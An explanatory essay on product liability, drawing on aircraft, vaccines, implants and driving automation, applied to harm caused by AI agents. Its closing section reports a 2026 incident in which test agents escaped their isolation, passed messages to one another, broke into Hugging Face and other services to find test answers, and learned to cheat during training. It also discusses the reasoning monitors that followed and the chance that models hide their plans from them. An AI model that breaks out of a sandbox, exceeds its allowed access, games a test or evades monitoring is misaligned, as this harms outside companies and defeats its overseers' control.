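The published version of *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely once the manufacturer could no longer be sued. Tabarrok puts the decrease at about 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

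The working paper, which put the fall at about 11%, used US registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003 to compare aircraft over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the Act. It adjusted for each aircraft's model, age and year of manufacture. A separate test, using only models with aircraft that turned 18 after the Act, gave almost the same result. When Helland and Tabarrok tested the data as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, so ageing alone doesn't seem to explain it.

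In their model, an accident causes a loss L, and the manufacturer pays a share s of it. The owner keeps adding care until

(fall in accident probability) × (1 − s) × L = cost of the extra care

Suppose, using invented figures, that a night flight is worth $200 to an aircraft's owner and carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would cost the owner's family $3 million. The expected loss is $300, so the owner should stay on the ground. If the family could recover half the loss from the manufacturer, the owner would count only $150 and would fly. Once the manufacturer is shielded from liability, the family can recover nothing from it, and the owner counts the full $300 again.

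Owners did become more cautious. Pilots of shielded aircraft were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. In the working paper's main estimate, the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which was already uncommon, fell by about two-thirds. Some of the improvement therefore came from less flying, and owners lost the benefit of the flights they didn't take.

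It may seem odd that pilots, who risk their own lives, would be influenced by whether their families could sue Cessna. Another possible explanation is that injured passengers who couldn't sue the manufacturer had more reason to sue the pilot or owner, who would then have had more to lose from an accident.

The retailer that controls an AI agent's login is in a similar position to the aircraft owner. But unlike the maker of an old aircraft, the developer can usually still update the agent after selling it. Shielding the developer from liability would therefore weaken its incentive to fix known faults, an effect that the aircraft study was designed to exclude.

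### The whooping-cough vaccine

In the early 1980s American children received a combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, known as DPT. Parents sued its makers, alleging that the whooping-cough component had caused brain damage. Later research mostly failed to support this link. Polinsky and Shavell cite work by the economist Richard Manning, who counted an average of two suits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, but its price rose about twenty-fold as a result of the suits, and over a million fewer preschool children were vaccinated. Legal costs came to about five dollars for every dollar that victims received.

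Lawsuits led two of the three US makers of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis (DTP) vaccine to withdraw from the market, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Plaintiffs usually claim far more than they win, so the expected cost was much lower, but a large drug company has little reason to risk its other businesses for a cheap vaccine.

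The makers also had few ways to reduce the risk. Japan had used a purified vaccine with fewer side effects since 1981, but US regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) cites a court that rejected a claim against Lederle because no safer vaccine could have won approval when Lederle made its vaccine.

Vaccinating a child also protects other children, but the vaccine's maker can't charge those children's parents for the protection. Like the cloud-bill developer, vaccine makers therefore paid for the harm their vaccines caused but received only part of the benefit.

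Congress replaced most of these lawsuits with a no-fault scheme in 1986. Families apply to a federal fund financed by a tax on each dose. They have to show that the vaccine caused the injury, though the law presumes this for certain injuries that appear within a set time. They don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless. Makers no longer pay for unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings, but they can still be liable for a contaminated batch.

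The scheme removed the main reason to leave the market, but it also removed an incentive to improve the vaccine. The tax per dose doesn't depend on how many injuries a maker's product causes, so a maker that develops a safer vaccine pays the same as one that doesn't. Regulators and doctors have to push makers to improve safety instead. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a product that regulators test for years before sale. It would be a worse one for AI agents, which developers can release without any comparable test.

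### A few cents' worth of Teflon

Liability can also reach companies that supply only a material. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke up inside patients' jaws and Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had received a few cents for the material in each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. It then stopped supplying materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers also cut back.

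DuPont presumably found it simpler to leave the implant market than to raise its price for Teflon. It could in principle have charged much more, since Teflon was a tiny part of an implant's price. But implants were a very small market for DuPont, and nobody could say what price would cover the risk.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared how innovation changed after the lawsuits in implants and in technologies that the lawsuits had not affected. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while suppliers' patenting of new polymers did not change significantly. Implant makers and their patients therefore bore most of the damage from lawsuits against other companies. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials, unless they failed to meet the buyer's specifications or also made or sold the implant.

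Companies that supply AI models to other developers could face similar claims, as Google did in the Character.AI case.

### When companies invent their way out

In late 2009, news media reported that CT scanners had given some hospital patients far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used patents and regulatory clearances to compare radiation devices with other medical devices before and after the scare. Afterward, makers of radiation devices developed more technologies to reduce the risk and launched more new products.

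This study is weaker evidence about liability than the implant study, because the law had not changed. Makers may have feared lawsuits, but hospitals also wanted safer machines. The study's *Online Appendices* (2020) show that the US Food and Drug Administration also took much longer to approve radiation devices after the scare. That delay should have reduced the number of new products, which makes the increase more striking.

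Scanner makers had an advantage over DuPont because their customers would pay for safer scanners. In *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2023) point out that safety features differ both in how much buyers want them and in how well they protect the company in court. A scanner that needs less radiation does well on both counts. An AI agent that can restore deleted files probably does too, whereas a longer warning in the documentation protects the developer but attracts no customers.

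Lawsuits seem to delay products more than research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo tracked leading medical device companies and found that after a lawsuit, the defendant and its rivals introduced fewer new products of the same type. Other types of device were unaffected, and the companies did not patent less.

The amount of liability also matters. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research and development (R&D) intensity (R&D spending as a share of sales). Low to moderate liability costs were associated with higher R&D intensity, and very high costs with lower intensity. At the average level, liability raised R&D intensity by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on R&D spent 2.3%. The effect was stronger for research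 on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to make their products safer.

Liability may not have caused the extra research, because companies that launch many new products may both spend more on research and attract more lawsuits. Still, the result fits the other cases. A moderate threat of liability gives a company a reason to look for a safer design, but a company that expects to lose money on any design it can think of has no reason to keep looking.

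Courts may also treat new dangers more harshly than familiar ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a new product can be safer overall and still pose a new kind of risk. If courts penalise that risk more heavily, companies will keep selling the older, more dangerous product. An AI agent that made half as many mistakes as a technician could face the same problem if its mistakes were less familiar.

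### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell use the aircraft and vaccine cases in a broader argument against product liability. They argue that makers of widely sold products already have good reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards. Liability should therefore be judged by how much safety it adds. They found no measurable improvement in safety from liability for the three such products that researchers had studied, which were light aircraft, cars and the DPT vaccine. Most victims also have some insurance, and the legal system spends about a dollar for every dollar it delivers to them.

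These legal costs can discourage useful purchases. In one of their examples, a widget costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, so anyone who values it at more than $11 should buy it. If the manufacturer and the customer each expect legal costs of 40 cents per widget, the effective price rises to $11.80. A customer who values the widget at $11.50 doesn't buy it, and society loses 50 cents.

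Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Polinsky and Shavell would deny compensation even to someone whose toaster caught fire because its maker had ignored the danger. But the studies they cite only compare product safety under stricter liability with safety under ordinary negligence law, and none shows how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual. An aircraft that doesn't stay in the air is useless, so its maker would work hard to prevent crashes even if no one could sue, and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs.

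Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits, which often uncover the information that customers and regulators rely on. If several systems encourage safety, it isn't obvious that liability is the one to remove. They cite 1983 interviews in which executives of large companies indicated that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave them no clear direction. Finally, they value liability because it lets an injured person hold a company to account, a benefit that Polinsky and Shavell leave out. Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010).

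The 1994 aircraft law comes closer to the test Goldberg and Zipursky ask for, because it barred even negligence claims against manufacturers of old aircraft. But those aircraft had already been designed, so the law's effects show how owners behave when manufacturers aren't liable, but little about how Cessna would design a new aircraft if nobody could ever sue over it.

The two sides disagree less about AI agents than it first appears. Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends on strong regulation and well-informed customers, but AI agents don't go through years of testing like vaccines or inspections like aircraft. They also make an exception for harm to strangers, who aren't the company's customers. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion the next quarter, because most of the people the spill harmed weren't deciding where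 to buy petrol. The retailer might change suppliers after its agent deleted the courier company's records, but the courier company buys nothing from the developer and so can't take its business elsewhere. Even critics of product liability would therefore see a case for letting the courier company sue.

### Which AI companies would leave?

A company is most likely to abandon a product when the possible damages are large compared with its revenue, when it earns little from the risky use, and when it knows of no safer design. AI companies differ widely on all three.

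Liability would probably make a leading model developer improve its own coding agents instead of withdrawing them, because it earns large sums from them and knows how to prevent many of their accidents. The developer may behave more like DuPont when another company builds a risky product on its model. Suppose it earns $300,000 a year in profit from start-ups whose agents manage servers for clinics, and expects those agents to cost it $400,000 in damages and legal fees. (These figures are invented.) It could raise its price, but if clinics are a tiny part of its business, it may forbid that use. The clinics would then lose the agents, even if the agents were worth $10 million to them.

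A start-up that sells only one agent may be less likely to leave the market than a richer developer, even though a single large accident could cost it more than it has ever earned. DuPont and the vaccine makers had other profitable businesses to protect, whereas a start-up that couldn't pay a large judgment has little to lose by staying. If richer developers withdrew, customers might turn to companies with fewer safeguards and no money to compensate victims, much as some pilots turned to homebuilt aircraft. Requiring insurance would reduce this problem, but it could also force out careful start-ups that insurers refuse to cover.

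Publishers of open-weight models have the strongest reasons to stop releasing them. They release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A publisher may earn nothing from a copy that someone builds into an agent, and it can't recall or update that copy. Like Cessna, it could face lawsuits over a product it released many years earlier, but Cessna was paid for each aircraft. Safer design offers limited protection because users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

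The EU directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software reduces this pressure. Without such an exemption, strict liability could stop developers from publishing models that researchers and small companies use safely. Such liability would do less to prevent harm from models already published, since people could keep using their copies.

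## How has liability shaped cars and driving automation?

Carmakers have stayed in business through decades of lawsuits, so their record shows how liability affects a product that its makers won't withdraw. Since the mid-2010s they have also sold software that steers and brakes for the driver. Driving automation is the closest precedent for AI agents, because in both cases a person delegates a task to a machine whose mistakes may harm someone else.

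### The duty to protect people in a crash

In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. He sued General Motors, claiming that a better steering design would have reduced his injuries, but not that the design had caused the crash. General Motors replied that cars are not meant to collide, so it had no duty to make them safer in a collision. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument in a separate case in 1966.

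In *Erling David Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (Gibson, 1968), the Eighth Circuit held that a car manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit injuries in the "second collision", when the passenger hits the inside of the car. The court reasoned that manufacturers can foresee crashes, citing an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. Manufacturers don't have to build an accident-proof car, or "one that floats on water".

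Other American courts came to accept this duty, known as crashworthiness. The manufacturer owes damages only for the enhanced injury, meaning the harm beyond what a reasonably designed car would have allowed. If a driver would have broken a leg anyway, but a badly placed steering shaft also fractured his skull, the manufacturer pays only for the skull fracture. In Calfee and Craswell's equations, a limit of this kind removes the incentive to be too cautious. The drawback is that someone has to work out how badly the driver would have been hurt in a reasonably designed car.

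Gibson's reasoning applies easily to AI agents. Developers know that some of their agents will delete the wrong files, so a court could expect them to limit the damage, for example by making deletions reversible.

### What lawsuits added to other pressures

Regulators had addressed the steering-column hazard in Larsen before the court ruled. Federal standards limiting how far a steering column could move backward in a crash took effect in January 1968, two months before the ruling, and General Motors had already fitted energy-absorbing columns to its 1967 cars.

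Insurers and buyers push for safety too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it added a harder test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first eleven models did well. Manufacturers redesigned many cars to improve their scores, although no law required them to pass.

It is therefore hard to say how much lawsuits improved safety. Polinsky and Shavell found no measurable effect for cars, though in a reply to their critics (2010) they denied having said that liability never makes products safer. In *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, Garber and Adams (1998) called the evidence on the economic effects of product liability "sketchy". Researchers can't observe most of the decisions that matter, and settlements are often confidential.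 After searching legal newsletters and newspapers and telephoning lawyers, Garber and Adams found only 93 verdicts against carmakers from 1985 to 1996. Liability, regulation and public interest in safety also grew over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

A verdict can affect more than the case it decides. A manufacturer may face dozens of suits over the same model, and the results of five or ten trials can set the price for settling the rest. Trials also attract reporters, whose stories may prompt a federal investigation, a recall or a fall in sales. Garber and Adams cite research by John Graham, who thought bad publicity, some of it generated by victims' lawyers, had contributed to a sharp fall in sales of the Jeep CJ-5, which had a reputation for rolling over. But he doubted that lawsuits were a main reason for the declining sales of the Ford Pinto, a car notorious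 for fuel-tank fires.

People in the car industry say that lawsuits influence design. A columnist for Automotive Testing Technology International ranks the risk of litigation above regulations and standards as a design concern. *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, a 1994 chapter, complains that engineers can't criticise their own designs freely because even a sketch on a napkin might end up in court. By contrast, an advocacy report hosted by the law firm Decof credits court cases with making cars safer, and claims that in the 1960s manufacturers spent about $700 per car on styling changes and 23 cents on safety. All three sources have an interest in the question. Still, the engineers' complaint matches the problem of AI developers who avoid tests because the results could be used against them.

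### Benavides v. Tesla

Engineers grade driving automation by how much it leaves to the driver. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no driver within the area it was built for.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash in Key Largo in April 2019, when George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S on a two-lane road. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph Autopilot allowed there, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but sounded no alarm and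 didn't brake. It hit the Chevrolet at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The claimants criticised two design choices. First, Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. They argued that General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable roads. Second, Autopilot shut off for the rest of a trip if the driver ignored too many warnings, but the driver could cancel this "strikeout" by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, which Tesla recorded but did little about.

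Tesla argued, with some good evidence, that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, and one of the claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone even without Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. If the $42 million covers a third of the loss, the whole loss was nearly $130 million, and the roughly $242 million Tesla owes is almost twice that. In the cloud-bill example, a developer that expected to pay double the harm became too cautious.

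But the case was unusual because the victims were bystanders. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. As a hypothetical example, suppose that nine victims in ten were drivers who recovered nothing, and the tenth was a bystander who was awarded damages worth twice the harm. Tesla would then pay for about a fifth of the total harm.

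In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The appeal is pending after briefs filed in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The tugboat owners lost a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla would still owe about $170 million after that reduction.

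Since the verdict, Tesla has settled other suits, including one over a pedestrian's death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*) and another over a death involving Autopilot (Carscoops, 2026, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*). Settlements compensate families, but they don't show other companies which designs a jury would reject.

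A regulator prompted the clearest change to Autopilot, which came before the verdict. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled the affected cars to update their software. One of the claimants' experts thought the new rules for suspending inattentive drivers would probably have stopped McGee from using Autopilot that day. But Tesla still didn't restrict the system to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened another investigation after noting 20 crashes in recalled cars.

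### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the machine and the company behind it.

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had not designed that software to alert the person behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking down instead of at the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

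Elish's idea allows that the human may also be at fault, and Vasquez and McGee should both have been watching the road. But a company can predict such lapses and still design a system that depends on them never happening. Naming a supervisor then shifts the blame, possibly without reducing the number of people hurt.

Supervision does prevent some crashes. Both sides in the Tesla case agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision or made it less severe. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at 62 mph. When drivers take over in time, there is no accident report, so crash statistics leave out the crashes that supervision prevents.

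Whether supervision is enough depends on how attention changes as the automation improves. If the system makes e dangerous mistakes per mile and the driver catches a share c of them, the number that get through is

e × (1 − c)

To take another invented example, suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes one every 5,000 miles, but its driver trusts it more and catches only 90%. One mistake then gets through every 50,000 miles, which makes the improved version twice as dangerous. It would be safer than the original only if the driver caught more than 95% of its mistakes or the system made far fewer.

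Holding drivers liable should encourage them to pay attention, much as owners of old aircraft became more careful once they couldn't sue the manufacturer. But McGee already risked his own life whenever he looked away, and he still had 23 strikeouts. Tesla could have changed the reset rule for every car at once.

### Drive Pilot and its withdrawal

By contrast, Mercedes-Benz announced in 2022 that it would accept responsibility for the car's driving while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was in control, as long as the driver took over when asked. The driver could meanwhile watch a film. This promise didn't replace ordinary compensation law, but it made it much harder for Mercedes to blame a driver for not watching the road.

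The company also limited where and when the system could be used. In the US, it worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, behind another car and at no more than 40 mph. A company that is responsible for a machine's driving has a strong reason to confine it to the easiest conditions, because doing so reduces both the chance of an accident and the number of miles on which one could happen.

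Few customers wanted Mercedes's Level 3 system, and the company put the programme on hold in January 2026 (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). WardsAuto reported that the new S-Class would instead get a more capable Level 2 system in the US while Mercedes worked on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system and that Stellantis shelved one in 2025. In Germany, such a system cost €6,000–7,000 and regularly switched itself off.

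The companies blamed costs and weak demand, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites supplier changes and restrictive regulation. There is no good evidence that fear of lawsuits was the deciding factor. But the retreat shows a weakness in letting carmakers choose whether to accept responsibility. If they leave the driver in charge, they can sell a system that works on far more roads and have a better defence when it crashes.

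### Waymo as operator

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs Level 4 cars with nobody behind the wheel. Its passengers have no controls to misuse and no duty to watch the road, so Waymo can't blame an inattentive driver. Victims still have to prove negligence or a defect unless Waymo settles. Because Waymo operates the cars, each extra mile brings it both a fare and some added risk of a claim. This gives it a reason to consider how much its cars drive as well as how carefully. Tesla, by contrast, earns most of its money when it sells the car, and the owner's insurance usually covers much of the risk from later driving.

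Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 82% lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

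These are the company's own comparisons, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat the analysis. The human figure for all injuries includes an adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures are weak evidence about other places. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to establish how often they kill people, since human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over that distance at the average US rate.

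Waymo's record shows that a company can accept the operator's role, expand and be much safer than human drivers, but not that liability made it safe. Waymo also needs permits and public trust, and it saw California suspend its rival Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors later closed Cruise's robotaxi business.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

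Mercedes could choose whether to accept responsibility, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will remove that choice for companies that want to sell a car as self-driving. The government must first authorise the car, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must answer for how the car drives. The Act requires safety principles under which such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

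A person in the car who could take the controls is called the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving, but is still responsible for matters like insurance and passengers' seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity lasts through a set handover period, so the company can't hand back control a second before impact and leave the user to take the blame. If nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

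Regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw authorisation. Hiding safety information from them can be a crime, and so can marketing a car in a way that misleads drivers into thinking it can drive itself. Autopilot as McGee used it would not qualify as self-driving, so he would still count as an ordinary driver in Britain, but Tesla would have to take care that the name did not mislead drivers.

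Compensation is governed mostly by an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove a defect, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The insurer has more money and expertise than an injured cyclist, so the manufacturer is more likely to face a serious claim. The scheme remains untested, since the government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

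### What this means for approval prompts

An AI agent that asks for approval before each step resembles a Level 2 car. The software does the work, and the user takes responsibility by clicking "yes". If users check as little as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the prompt prevents few accidents but makes the user a "moral crumple zone", the person blamed when the software fails.

*Benavides* suggests that a developer can't rely on those clicks when its agent harms a stranger. Its logs may show a user approving forty commands in a minute, just as Tesla's showed McGee's strikeouts. A jury could ask why the developer collected that evidence and let the agent continue. The developer could pause the agent after a run of hasty approvals and prevent the user from clearing the pause with a restart. If it built the agent only for test environments, it could block access to live databases instead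 of just stating the limit in the manual.

A developer could also copy Drive Pilot by accepting responsibility for a limited set of tasks, such as moving unused files to an archive, and letting the agent do them without asking. Users would then approve only the remaining tasks, and might read those prompts more carefully. But customers might prefer rivals that let their agents do everything and left the responsibility with users.

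The comparison with cars has limits. Every driver in a country must follow the same traffic rules, so a court can easily tell that running a stop sign was wrong, but there are no comparable rules on which storage volumes an agent may delete. Regulators can also count crashes per mile and compare them with police records of human driving. An error rate per task would be harder to interpret for agents, because their tasks might include both spelling corrections and bank transfers, and nobody keeps a national record of files that technicians delete by mistake. Without such a benchmark, a British-style rule that agents must be as safe as a careful and competent human would be very hard to apply.

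Most countries and nearly all US states also require car insurance, so an injured pedestrian can usually collect some compensation, while the courier company may collect nothing.

Supervision should work better for agents than for cars in one respect. A car can't stop in the middle of a motorway to wait for advice, but an agent about to delete a storage volume can usually wait until morning. Its developer could send the few irreversible requests to someone who knows what is on the volume and give them time to check.

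## What have AI developers done in response to lawsuits so far?

Courts took decades to settle what carmakers owe people in crashes, and the main lawsuits over break-ins by AI agents date only from autumn 2026. Families have been suing chatbot makers since 2024, so those cases provide a somewhat longer record of how AI developers respond to lawsuits.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including an experimental one it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to leave each other messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed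 five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the agents also hacked four other services.

Nobody had told the agents to do this, but OpenAI had given them tasks that might be impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during the experimental model's training, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test.

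In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how important that discovery was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### Two lawsuits over one break-in

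Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Both plaintiffs sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They want a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, and neither is asking for damages for Hugging Face.

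As Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI's practices broke California's law against computer crime. That law mainly covers people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission, so the case may depend on whose knowledge counts. LASST alleges that the agents knew, and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind.

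OpenAI's own report gives some support to the first claim. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but still leaned toward pursuing its goal. But if the law treats an AI agent as a tool, the agent can't know anything in the legal sense. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously, but LASST would probably still have to show that a person had the required knowledge. The closest evidence of this is that the team saw the unauthorised internet use in May, weeks before any agent reached Hugging Face. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property. LASST argues that the incident diverted its work and resources, and OpenAI will presumably reply that this isn't enough.

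The case brought by Bonta, the California Attorney General, depends less on what the agents knew. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. A judge who agreed that the testing is a nuisance could order OpenAI to remove the danger. That would work more like regulation than like damages, because the court, not the company, would decide which precautions were worth their cost.

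It is unclear how much money is at stake, because the total depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If 80 incidents counted as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, far less than the $4 million to $15 million that experts told Forlini OpenAI had probably spent on computing just to investigate the hack. But if a million misled users each counted as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

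Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Without a list, it is hard to judge how serious the incidents were, because "loss of control" could cover anything from a serious break-in to an agent opening a forbidden web page. Bonta blames OpenAI for the missing detail. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

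OpenAI has confirmed the break-in and the missed warning in May. No court has yet ruled on whether it knowingly took inadequate precautions, put growth before safety or deceived anyone. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it, while OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face.

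In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Boone reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This claim has some basis, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models entered outside systems during tests in 2026. In Anthropic's cases, a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, though the models had been told they were in a simulation.

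### What OpenAI changed before anyone sued

OpenAI announced most of its changes in August, before either suit was filed and before Bonta announced an investigation. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It built more isolated test environments and began to require automatic monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. The monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff must then stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Forlini puts the average extra computing at 20% for the affected parts of training.

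These look like real safety measures. When OpenAI ran its current monitor on records of the incident, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test was generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and the next intrusion may look different. Models may also learn to keep their real plans out of their written reasoning, a risk that OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters the company had designed its training to minimise.

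The other unknown is how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that it checks a million runs a week, catches nine of the ten dangerous ones, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would then get about 109 alerts, of which 100 would be false. That might still be worthwhile if a false alarm wastes only an hour of computing and a missed dangerous run exposes another company's passwords. But without the real figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the monitoring is over-cautious.

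OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same tests when it gave them the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. So agents on sale may be much safer than the experimental ones. OpenAI still had reason to test the models without that setup, since it wanted to know what they could do with fewer safeguards. Isolation and monitoring are better remedies here because they limit the damage without hiding the ability being tested.

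Another change directly affects how much risk the models take. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the training works, agents like the ones that spent days on insoluble problems would give up sooner. They might also give up on hard problems that they could have solved, which would leave users worse off.

The published tests would be awkward for OpenAI in a negligence case. Victims usually struggle to show that a missing precaution would have prevented the harm. But OpenAI already had monitors, used them on most of its internal coding work, left them off these tests, and has since published its opinion that the current one would have given more than a day's warning. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring", and an expert witness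 would say roughly the same about industry custom. California's rules of evidence generally stop a claimant from using a later repair to prove earlier carelessness, but it is less clear that they exclude the investigation that led to the repair.

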